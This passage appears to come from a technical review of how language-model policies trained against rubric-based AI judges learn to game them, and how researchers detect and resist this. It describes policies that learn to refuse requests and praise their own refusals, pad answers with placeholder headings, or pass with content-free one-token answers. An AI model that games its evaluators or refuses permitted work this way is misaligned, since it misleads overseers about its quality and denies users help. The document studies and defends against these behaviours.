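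At least part of the decline came from outdated training, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers graded them better. These newer judges also remained fairly good at grading the older models' answers. The stronger models' answers might also be harder to grade, because a strong model's mistakes can be more convincing.

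## How can one tell whether a change in score is real?

A model's average score can rise because its answers have improved, because it has learned to game the judge, or because the judge has become more lenient. The average alone doesn't show which of these happened. Finding out requires a comparison with something the change couldn't have affected, such as a scorer not used in training or a fixed set of old answers.

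### Checks during training

The simplest check on a training run is to compare the proxy score with a reference score at regular intervals. The size of the gap means little on its own, because one scorer may be stricter than the other and the method of calculation can create a gap. For instance, Mahmoud and colleagues gave credit for a criterion in their reference score only when all three models on the panel accepted it. If each model accepts 95% of the criteria that an answer meets, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three accept only 86%. The panel's score would then be lower than a single judge's even without gaming.

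A policy can't have learned to game its judge before training starts, so the gap at the first check measures these harmless differences. The warning sign is a gap that grows after that, as in this invented run.

| Training step | Proxy score | Reference score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

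The proxy and reference scores both rise by 0.10 in the first 100 steps, so that gain is probably real. In the last 100 steps, the proxy rises by 0.06 while the reference falls slightly. Over the whole run, the proxy gains 0.23 and the reference only 0.12, so about half of the proxy's gain is unconfirmed.

The gap between the proxy and reference scores can grow without gaming, because a judge's severity can depend on the quality of the work. If the reference panel is harder on good answers than on weak ones, as some AI judges are with essays, the gap will widen as answers improve. A reference score that falls while the proxy score keeps rising is much harder to explain without gaming. Gaming can also leave the gap steady if it raises both scores. Liu and colleagues' policies, for example, learned to refuse requests and praise their own refusals, and they got high marks from both the training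 judge and the reference judge.

### A check without a second judge

Running three leading models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write each of those answers with the rubric and without it, and average the difference:

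$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o_{ij})\Big]$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *K* is the number of answers to each, and $o_{ij}$ is the *j*th answer to prompt *i*. The symbol ℓ stands for the logarithm of an answer's probability, averaged over its tokens so that long answers don't count for more.

The gap is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric in view is less likely without it. A gap of −0.3 means that a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap should shrink towards zero.

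In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 during training. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate highly. The timing of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. With a weak judge, a developer could have used the gap to decide roughly when to stop, though 100 steps is a wide margin in runs of under 500.

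The measure also can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, but when the panel graded without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's.

### Finding the onset in the training log

Another approach is to look for gaming in the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in the judge for their CHERRL experiments and built an AI agent that reads the training log. The agent sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step. It isn't told that the judge has a planted bias or which part of a score came from it.

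It starts by comparing early answers with late ones and guesses what has changed, such as a sudden increase in certain words. It then writes code to count that feature across the log, narrows down the step at which the feature began to rise sharply, and checks whether high-scoring answers contain it. If no guess passes these checks, it raises no alarm.

The table compares the best version of the agent with a simpler monitor that examines each step separately. Onset is the first step at which Wang and colleagues' own measures, which use the hidden scores, indicate gaming.

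| Run | Onset | Log-reading agent | Step-by-step monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent found gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of when the gaming began were off by a total of 120 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where gaming grew so slowly that the onset could reasonably be anywhere from step 301 to step 443. The simpler monitor missed the gaming in half the runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. One answer with a warm closing line looks harmless, and the pattern appears only when one compares many answers over time. General-purpose coding agents with the same log also detected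 gaming in every run, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps.

These results probably overstate how well the agent works. Each run had a single, consistent bias, while real judges have many small ones. All six runs contained gaming, so we can't tell from them how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also needs a log that extends well past the onset, because it works by comparing late answers with early ones. That makes it more useful for deciding which saved version of a model to keep than for stopping a run in time.

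### Was it the product or the judge?

After a product launches, its developers usually watch the average score and investigate when it falls. A fall points to a problem with the product only if the judge has stayed the same, and a company that rents its judge may not know when it changes. The same condition applies to the claim in Google's product announcement *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* that if customers score tests and live traffic consistently, a drift in production points to a problem with the agent and not with the measurement.

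In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li proposes a way to find out which one changed. It resembles the trend scoring that school testing programmes use, but it runs continuously:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with human grades. The judge scores them all, which gives its usual gap from the human grades.
2. While the product runs, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. In Li's main experiments there were 200 anchors, and the judge rescored one for every five new answers.
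3. One running test looks for a fall in the quality of new answers. A second looks for a change, up or down, in the judge's gap from the human grades on the anchors.
4. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of answers after the product test does, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the product test raises an alarm in that time, the verdict is that the product got worse.

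The method works because a worse product can't change the anchors' scores. The last step needs a waiting period because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which may trigger the product test before the anchor test has enough evidence.

The running tests use a form of betting. The anchor test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, at each rescoring, that the judge's gap from the human grade has moved. For a judge that has become more lenient, the stake after *n* rescorings is

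$$S_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the latest gap on a scale from 0 to 1, $g_0$ is the usual gap, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. The test for a harsher judge reverses the subtraction. If the judge hasn't changed, every bet is fair and the stake tends to go nowhere. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring goes on. If every gap is 0.1 above the usual one and λ is 1, the stake grows by 10% each time and passes 100 at the 49th rescoring.

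A more familiar method is to run a z-test on the latest scores, which checks whether their average differs from the baseline by more than would usually happen by chance. At the usual threshold, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, but repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. When Li ran a z-test after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

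### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge built on Google's Gemini. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers, with the change after the first 300. In the first test, a newer and slightly more lenient version of the model replaced the old one. The method detected this in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after the change. Elsewhere, the paper reports a detection rate of 97%, apparently because it leaves out two alarms that came before the change. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the method detected the same update in 50 of 60 runs.

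After the update, the method never identified the product as the cause of the score change, but this test was easy because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. Li made the second test harder by giving the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. With a period of 50, it wrongly identified the product in 29 runs. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, a period of 300 gave the right result in all 120 runs.

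In half of those 120 runs the product had also got worse, and the method counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too. A team that receives this verdict therefore knows only that it can't trust the alarm until it has dealt with the judge, and its product may also have got worse.

With too few anchors, the method can attribute changes in the judge to the product. In a simulation with 50 anchors, rescored once for every 20 answers, it did so for 48 of 60 changes that were entirely the judge's. The method also missed 17 of 60 real declines in the product on the first dataset because the product monitor was too weak. The full system costs about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every answer. A version that costs 21% as much misses most declines.

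The anchors can also go out of date. If people revise their standard, as Shankar and colleagues' participants did, a judge that follows the new standard will seem to have drifted from the old grades. And like any rescoring of old answers, the method can't reveal gaming.

### How many anchors are enough?

A developer who knows when an update happened can use a simpler test. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions of each judge score the same essays, then tested whether the average difference in score was zero. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the audit's five updates at least 86% of the time. The fifth update, which shifted scores by 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

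Comparing each essay's scores before and after the update removes the differences in quality between essays, which could otherwise hide a small shift. The remaining variation comes from how unevenly the update affected individual essays. In the most uniform case, the score differences had a standard deviation of 47 points, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a 19-point shift hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error is under 5 points.

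This monitor needs no human grades, only saved scores from the old version. It suits a single test at a known update. A team that repeats it every week with a 5% false-alarm rate can expect two or three false alarms a year, a problem that Li's running test avoids.

Correcting a judge's severity requires human grades. Sunkavalli calculated each judge's average difference from the human scores on a small sample of essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores, and then measured the typical error on other essays.

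| Human-graded essays used | Typical error (out of 1,000) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays provide most of the benefit. A correction that also stretched or compressed the scale reduced the error to 154, but a more flexible one that matched the whole distribution of scores left an error of 178 because it overfitted the sample. No method brought the error near zero, since judges also disagree with people about which essays are better, and adjusting the scale can't correct that disagreement.

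The error that remains after correction matters most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 graded essays, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Correction worked better for averages. One update would have made a group of students' average score seem to fall by 133 points. Correcting each version separately reduced this false decline to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of trials. Sunkavalli planned these tests after seeing the main results, and the quality of the human scores is uncertain, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

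Errors in the human grades do little harm when the anchors serve only to detect a change in the judge, because the same errors are there before and after. When the anchors are used to correct scores, the errors carry into the result. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on research that found that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and recommends at least ten where the range of opinion matters. Where only the majority verdict matters, having more items with a few raters each is better.

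### Correcting a pass rate

Many judges only pass or fail an answer. Their errors then come in two kinds, described by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If *p* is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is

$$\text{observed} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

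Rearranging this gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a product's answers. Experts have graded a sample of the answers, and by their standard the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The corrected pass rate is 0.40/0.65, or about 62%.

The developers then train the product further against this judge. The product learns to write bad answers that pass, so the judge's specificity falls to 50% and the observed pass rate rises to 80%.

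| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Corrected with the old sensitivity and specificity | 62% | 77% | +15 |
| True pass rate | 62% | 67% | +5 |

The product improved by 5 points, but the uncorrected figures show a gain of 10, and the outdated correction raises that to 15. The correction was right when the experts did their grading, but it now makes the estimate of progress worse than no correction would, because the formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at a constant rate and gaming raises that rate.

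Even an up-to-date correction adds uncertainty. If the experts' sample contained only 50 bad answers, the rough estimate of specificity alone puts a margin of about 7 or 8 points on either side of the 62%. The uncertainty is greater with a judge that passes nearly everything. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on checking feedback. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. With a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, the observed pass rate can only range from 75%, when all the feedback is invalid, to 96%, when all of it is valid. The correction stretches that range to cover 0 to 100%, which makes any error in the observed rate almost five times as large. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

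### Fresh grades for current answers

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Li's product monitor also uses, avoids relying on old error rates. It combines a cheap score for every answer with expert grades for a small random sample of current ones:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's pass rate on all answers} + \text{average of (expert} - \text{judge) on the sample}$$

In the example above, suppose experts grade 300 of the product's new answers. The judge passes 240 of these and the experts pass 200, so the judge's pass rate is about 13 points too high. Subtracting 13 points from the overall 80% gives 67%, the true rate. The formula needs no assumption about how the judge's errors have changed, because the sample contains the new errors too.

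How much the judge's scores improve the estimate depends on how accurate the judge is. The experts' 300 grades alone would give a standard error of 2.7 points. Adding the judge's scores for 10,000 answers would reduce that only to 2.5, because this judge is so often wrong about bad answers. A judge that was right about 95% of both good and bad answers would reduce it to about 1.4.

Li cites several recent papers on drawing sound conclusions from an imperfect judge, including *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee and colleagues. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) proposes a minimum protocol for validating judges. Sunkavalli advises developers to keep the judge's version fixed where they can, rescore anchors on a schedule, and put scores from different versions on a common scale before combining them. The pass-rate example suggests that any report should also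 state when the experts did their grading and whether the model has trained against the judge since.

### When almost every alarm is false

When a judge looks for rare faults, most of its flags can be wrong even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious fault, and a judge catches every such answer but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises about ten false flags for each correct one, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 9%.

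*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used AI judges to look for faults such as bias, false claims and unearned praise. Staff reviewed what the judges flagged. Over six months the judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million checks, and a second judge disagreed with 94% of those flags. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could be sure that the products hadn't changed.

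The team revised 21 of its judges. It chose the best model for each judge, reworded the rubrics so that an answer would fail only for clear and serious faults, and for most judges required several runs of the same model to agree before flagging an answer. The old rubric on unearned praise, for example, could fail an answer for containing three encouraging phrases close together, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections.

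Failing an answer only when three runs all fail it removes most random false alarms. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer one time in ten at random, all three runs will do so only one time in 1,000. But a real fault that each run catches 90% of the time will get through 27% of the time. Repetition also does not correct a consistent misreading of the rubric, which is why the rewording was necessary.

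Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new judges on 2,482 invented test cases.

| | Old judges | New judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

These figures are totals for all 21 judges. The fall in false alarms is too large to be an accident, but the exact precision is doubtful because the team checked all the new flags by hand and dismissed many of the old ones with fixed rules. The new judges raised 19 more correct flags on the same cases, so either the old judges had missed real faults or the rules had dismissed some correct flags. If the rules did dismiss correct flags, the old precision was higher than 0.6%.

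The team also chose the new settings based on results from these same 2,482 cases, so the judges may do worse on others. Google's own guide, *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* from Chrome for Developers, recommends adjusting a judge until it matches human verdicts and then testing it on new inputs. The second step would show whether these judges do worse on new cases.

To check that the new judges weren't ignoring faults, the team wrote 570 answers with blatant ones, and the judges flagged them all. Some judges were tested on only 12 of these answers, though, and a judge that misses about a quarter of blatant faults could still flag all 12. The test also leaves out moderate faults, which the new rubrics deliberately let through more often. This was a reasonable tradeoff for MagicSchool, because the flags only guide later improvements and a separate system screens conversations as they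 happen. But a plot of flags over time would show a steep drop on the day the judges changed, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in the products.

### Why agreement among judges proves little

One can check a doubtful score with one or more additional judges, but they may agree because they share an error, as human raters and reward models can.

Suppose half of all answers are good, and each of three judges passes 95% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. An answer that all three pass is good 97% of the time if the judges' mistakes are unrelated, but only 76% of the time if the judges always make the same mistakes, the same as with one judge.

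Real judges fall somewhere in between, and several recent measurements suggest that they share a good deal of error. In Sunkavalli's audit, all 11 judges that scored the English essays were harsher than the trained human raters on all four sets. On one set, even the most lenient judge scored 24% of the scale below the humans. The judges' average was 31% below, so averaging 11 models from four companies would have given a stable but badly wrong result. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges, also from four companies, and found that every one had a strong bias towards certain writing styles. This bias measured 0.76 to 0.92, far more than the judges' tendency to favour an answer for its position. A vote among them would probably keep most of the style bias.

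AICET found that a majority vote among its 14 judges reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most of the judges tended to let the same kind of fault through. Rejecting an answer whenever at least four of the 14 objected reduced the error to 2.8%, because all the judges were too lenient. The same rule would increase the error with judges as harsh as those in the essay audit, so a developer needs human grades to know whether their judges are too lenient or too harsh.

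Some current advice gives agreement more weight than this evidence supports. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports on guidance from Google in October 2026 for auditing AI judges. It has three parts:

- Score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary.
- Compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using statistics that correct for chance agreement.
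- Use several judges, either with a separate one for each criterion or with at least two different models scoring the same output.

The second part is the most important, since the first tests only reliability. For the third, Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice, without immediate human review, when their evaluation is getting worse. That should work when one model changes and the other doesn't, but not when a policy learns a trick that fools both or when both have always had the same weakness.

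Other advice from Google in the same month relies more on people. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese news report, describes a test in which an AI judge wrongly failed three runs of a coding agent. The agent had carried out the required checks but hadn't mentioned them in its final answer, which was all the judge received. A second judge given only the final answer would probably have made the same mistake. Google recommends keeping a "golden set" of tasks for which experts have defined the correct behaviour, and testing against it whenever the system changes.

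A modest amount of human grading can also reduce error more than a large panel of AI judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* used five human-graded datasets to estimate how often each judge wrongly passed or failed an answer, then corrected for those mistakes. The largest error fell to 1.2%, less than half that of the best combination of 14 uncorrected judges.

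## Which changes make a rubric-based scorer harder to game?

Checks like these can show that a policy is gaming its scorer, but they don't stop it. To make gaming harder, developers can change the judge, the rubric or the way training uses the rubric. There are few good tests of these changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, many of them in mathematics and code. Only seven had tested, in a training run, a defence against wrong passes that a policy could exploit, and each covered one task or a few models.

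### Retraining the judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a serious fault in an AI judge when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words that might introduce a solution. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, passed these answers even though its prompt included the correct answer for comparison.

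The researchers then tried ten answers with no content on ten existing judges. The Qwen judge passed them 66.8% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 12.4%. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had the best combination of resistance and accuracy, and the rate of wrong passes rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five votes helped the largest model somewhat, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of wrong passes from 12.6% to 40.4%.

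To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled these sentences as incorrect answers. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the whole set, which included none of the ten test answers.

| Training of the judge | Content-free answers passed | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
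| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Ordinary graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Ordinary and content-free answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the average improvement came from the ordinary training. The content-free examples mattered more for the worst case and barely reduced accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues tested the new judge only on fixed answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study that trained policies against a judge hardened in a similar way. The average number of wrong passes per run fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight collapses that wrong passes had caused. But a new search found other content-free answers that the hardened judges passed 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies in those runs didn't exploit the remaining weaknesses, though a longer run or a more capable policy might.

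These judges only had to compare an answer with a known correct one. A rubric judge makes subtler mistakes, such as passing an answer that meets half of a criterion, and collecting examples of those takes human work. For instruction following, He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained a judge on people's verdicts about whether answers met each criterion, and report that it worked better than an ordinary prompted model. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, gained 6.7 points on a benchmark with expert-written rubrics when trained with their full method.

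### What a stronger judge costs

A developer can also pay for a better judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks, because Claude cost 20 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token.

The extra accuracy may also help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker for mathematics that was far more accurate than the standard one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A design that used less compute, consulting a small model only when a simple program had rejected an answer, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to training time. That design can accept good answers that the program wrongly rejected, but it can't catch the bad answers that the program passed, which are the ones a policy exploits. A strong judge also doesn't fix a poor rubric.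 Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel preferred the untrained model's answers once it stopped using the rubric.

Developers can instead leave the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that checks criteria with ordinary programs where possible and, for each remaining criterion, shows the judge only what it needs. Zhao and colleagues' results give some support to limiting what the judge sees. When they showed the 72-billion-parameter judge only the two answers to compare, without the question, its wrong passes on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, wrong passes fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many answers to such questions make no sense without the question.

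### Penalising known tricks

He and colleagues also added rubric criteria that penalise known ways of gaming the judge. They describe the effect only in words, so it is unclear how much of the 6.7 points came from these criteria and how much from the trained judge.

An ordinary penalty may be too small to matter, because a policy can make up for it elsewhere. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, therefore give some criteria a veto:

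$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times \prod_{k \in \text{veto}} s_k$$

Here *r* is the share of all criteria that the answer meets, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets veto criterion *k* and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria normally scores 0.9, but it scores 0 if the criterion it fails has a veto, so extra content cannot make the trick worthwhile. Li and colleagues credit earlier rewards of this kind to He and colleagues and to Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025).

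A veto also makes the judge's wrong fails more damaging. If a rubric has five veto criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 3% of the time, about 14% of good answers will score zero. RubricHub gives judges' errors on negative criteria as its reason for leaving out penalties altogether.

The larger limitation is that someone has to see a trick before writing a criterion against it, as with the flags ETS added to e-rater.

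### Adding criteria during training

A developer can look for new tricks while the policy is still training. Li and colleagues describe two methods that do this by comparing answers. OnlineRubrics, by Rezaei and colleagues (2025), compares answers from the current policy with those from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. RLER, the method used to train the research agent DR Tulu, compares all the current policy's answers to a prompt with one another.

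New rubric criteria don't necessarily remove an existing bias toward longer answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an AlpacaEval win rate of 55.0% for a policy trained with OnlineRubrics, compared with 33.5% for the original model. After correction for length, the trained policy's win rate was 30.4%, below the original model's 36.2%. The two sets of figures seem to come from different papers, so the comparison is rough, but longer answers probably account for much of the apparent gain.

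Li and colleagues argue that comparing a policy's answers only with one another, or with an older version's, can pick up differences that have nothing to do with quality. CARE adds a fixed reference answer for each prompt. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes this answer with the rubric in view, and two other models have to approve it. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the policy seems to have met a criterion only superficially, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a veto. Otherwise, it looks for the most important difference in quality and turns that into a new criterion. If the policy's answer is better, the new criterion rewards what makes it better.

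CARE concentrates on the top answer because errors among the best answers do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues gave the same reason for refining rubrics with excellent answers, but unlike their method, CARE keeps revising as the policy changes.

A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did the grading and rewriting, and Gemini 3 Pro compared the policies' answers with GPT-4.1's on 300 separate prompts. Only CARE's win rate kept improving throughout the 300 training steps; the alternatives included fixed rubrics, fixed rubrics with two general criteria against gaming, and OnlineRubrics. This is encouraging because Gemini had no part in the grading during training. However, Gemini had helped select the model answers used in training, and GPT-4.1 wrote those answers as well as the ones the policies had to beat. The test may therefore favour a method that steers policies towards answers like GPT-4.1's.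 The training was also fairly short, since Liu and colleagues' policies learned to praise their own refusals only after step 700.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues, whose *Rubric Armor* describes common defects in generated rubrics, try to find those defects before any policy can. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps:

1. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes a poor answer that passes every criterion. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, has to confirm that the answer has the claimed fault and that the fault matters.
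2. A third model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the poor answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. For the answer that placed Paris in Asia, the repair would add a check on the answer's other facts.

A scorer using RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine tests, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method, Zhang and colleagues' refinement with strong answers. Having the attacker write deliberately bad answers was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The rubrics grew only slightly, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group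 of tests, so the gain didn't come from longer lists.

Repairing a rubric helps more when the first draft is weak. On JudgeBench, repair raised accuracy by 11.5 points when a small Gemini model wrote the rubrics, but by only 0.9 points when the stronger GLM-5.1 wrote them.

The team then trained three small policies. The 7-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with repaired rubrics and to 30.2% with unrepaired ones. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, its average over five qualities rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with repaired rubrics and to 29.6 with unrepaired ones. The physicians who wrote the HealthBench criteria had no part in the training rubrics, so the policy can't have learned to game those criteria.

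Yang and colleagues reasonably call this indirect evidence of less gaming. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers during training and GPT-4.1 graded them afterwards, and two models from the same family may share weaknesses. Each policy also had fewer than 50 updates (three passes over 2,000 prompts, in batches of 128). Under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, quality rose for about 250 steps before it slipped, so runs this short provide little evidence about gaming that appears later in training.

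### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Rubric-ARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them. The training data are pairs of answers, with the preferred one labeled. The models take turns training, starting with the judge, and each stays fixed while the other trains. The judge earns a reward when it picks the preferred answer, and the rubric writer earns one when its rubric leads the judge to that answer.

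The writer and judge together picked the preferred answer 74.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for an earlier system that trained the two separately. Training the writer first lowered the average to 72.4%, probably because an unskilled judge gives the writer noisy feedback. The method was also faster, grading 100 prompts in 33.5 seconds, compared with 105 for the earlier system.

Rubric-ARM also improved the policies trained with it. With GRPO, it raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.2% to 44.8%, compared with 42.7% for a rival judge. But Xu and colleagues don't report how the training score compared with an independent score over the course of training, so the gain doesn't show that the scorer resists gaming.

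There is some reason to doubt that it would. The writer's reward depends only on predicting preferences, so the writer could learn to favour length, as reward models do. The rubrics may also work better with Rubric-ARM's own judge than with other judges. When RubricArmor tested Rubric-ARM's rubrics with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, accuracy was 68.5%, lower than with rubrics that the small Gemini model wrote in one attempt. That test also changed the task, because GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer separately, while Rubric-ARM's judge compares two.

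### Leaving out criteria at random

Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count at each training step, without changing the judge or the rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues first measured what happens without it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical rubrics, and every 20 steps both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to 1,000 HealthBench-Hard prompts. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's, the reference, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. A similar run on science questions was worse. The reference score on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, fell 21.5 points from its peak to about 46% at step 600. By then the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

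The researchers suspected that fixed criteria made such habits too dependable. Many generated rubrics include items like "well-organized", so an opening list of bullet points can earn credit on prompt after prompt. Their remedy drops a random share *f* of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

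Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. The $m_k$ values together are called a mask. All answers to a prompt must share one mask, because GRPO rewards each answer relative to the others. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Answer A meets the first four and answer B only the first two.

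| Criteria that count | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1/3 | 0/3 |

With a shared mask, A can tie with B but never lose. With separate masks, A might be scored on criteria 4 to 6 and B on 1 to 3. B would then win by 2/3 to 1/3, and training would reinforce the worse answer.

Dropout doesn't change what the reward favours on average. Let $u_i$ be the number of points by which answer *i* leads its group before GRPO rescales the scores, and $\delta_{k,i}$ the difference between its verdict on criterion *k* and the group's average. If training drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, then

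$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Dropping criteria shrinks the average lead by the same factor for every answer, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that. The remaining noise is greatest when a lead rests on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. When half the criteria drop out, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. Broad improvements therefore give training a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition and haven't shown that it causes their results.

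Dropout would probably slow gaming but not prevent it. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy didn't exploit a trick that was rewarded only half the time. Dropout doesn't create that situation, because honest work on the same criterion is also rewarded only half the time.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If two items both reward step-by-step organisation, dropping each criterion independently with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time. Block dropout groups items with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so it removes both half the time.

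### How much did dropout help?

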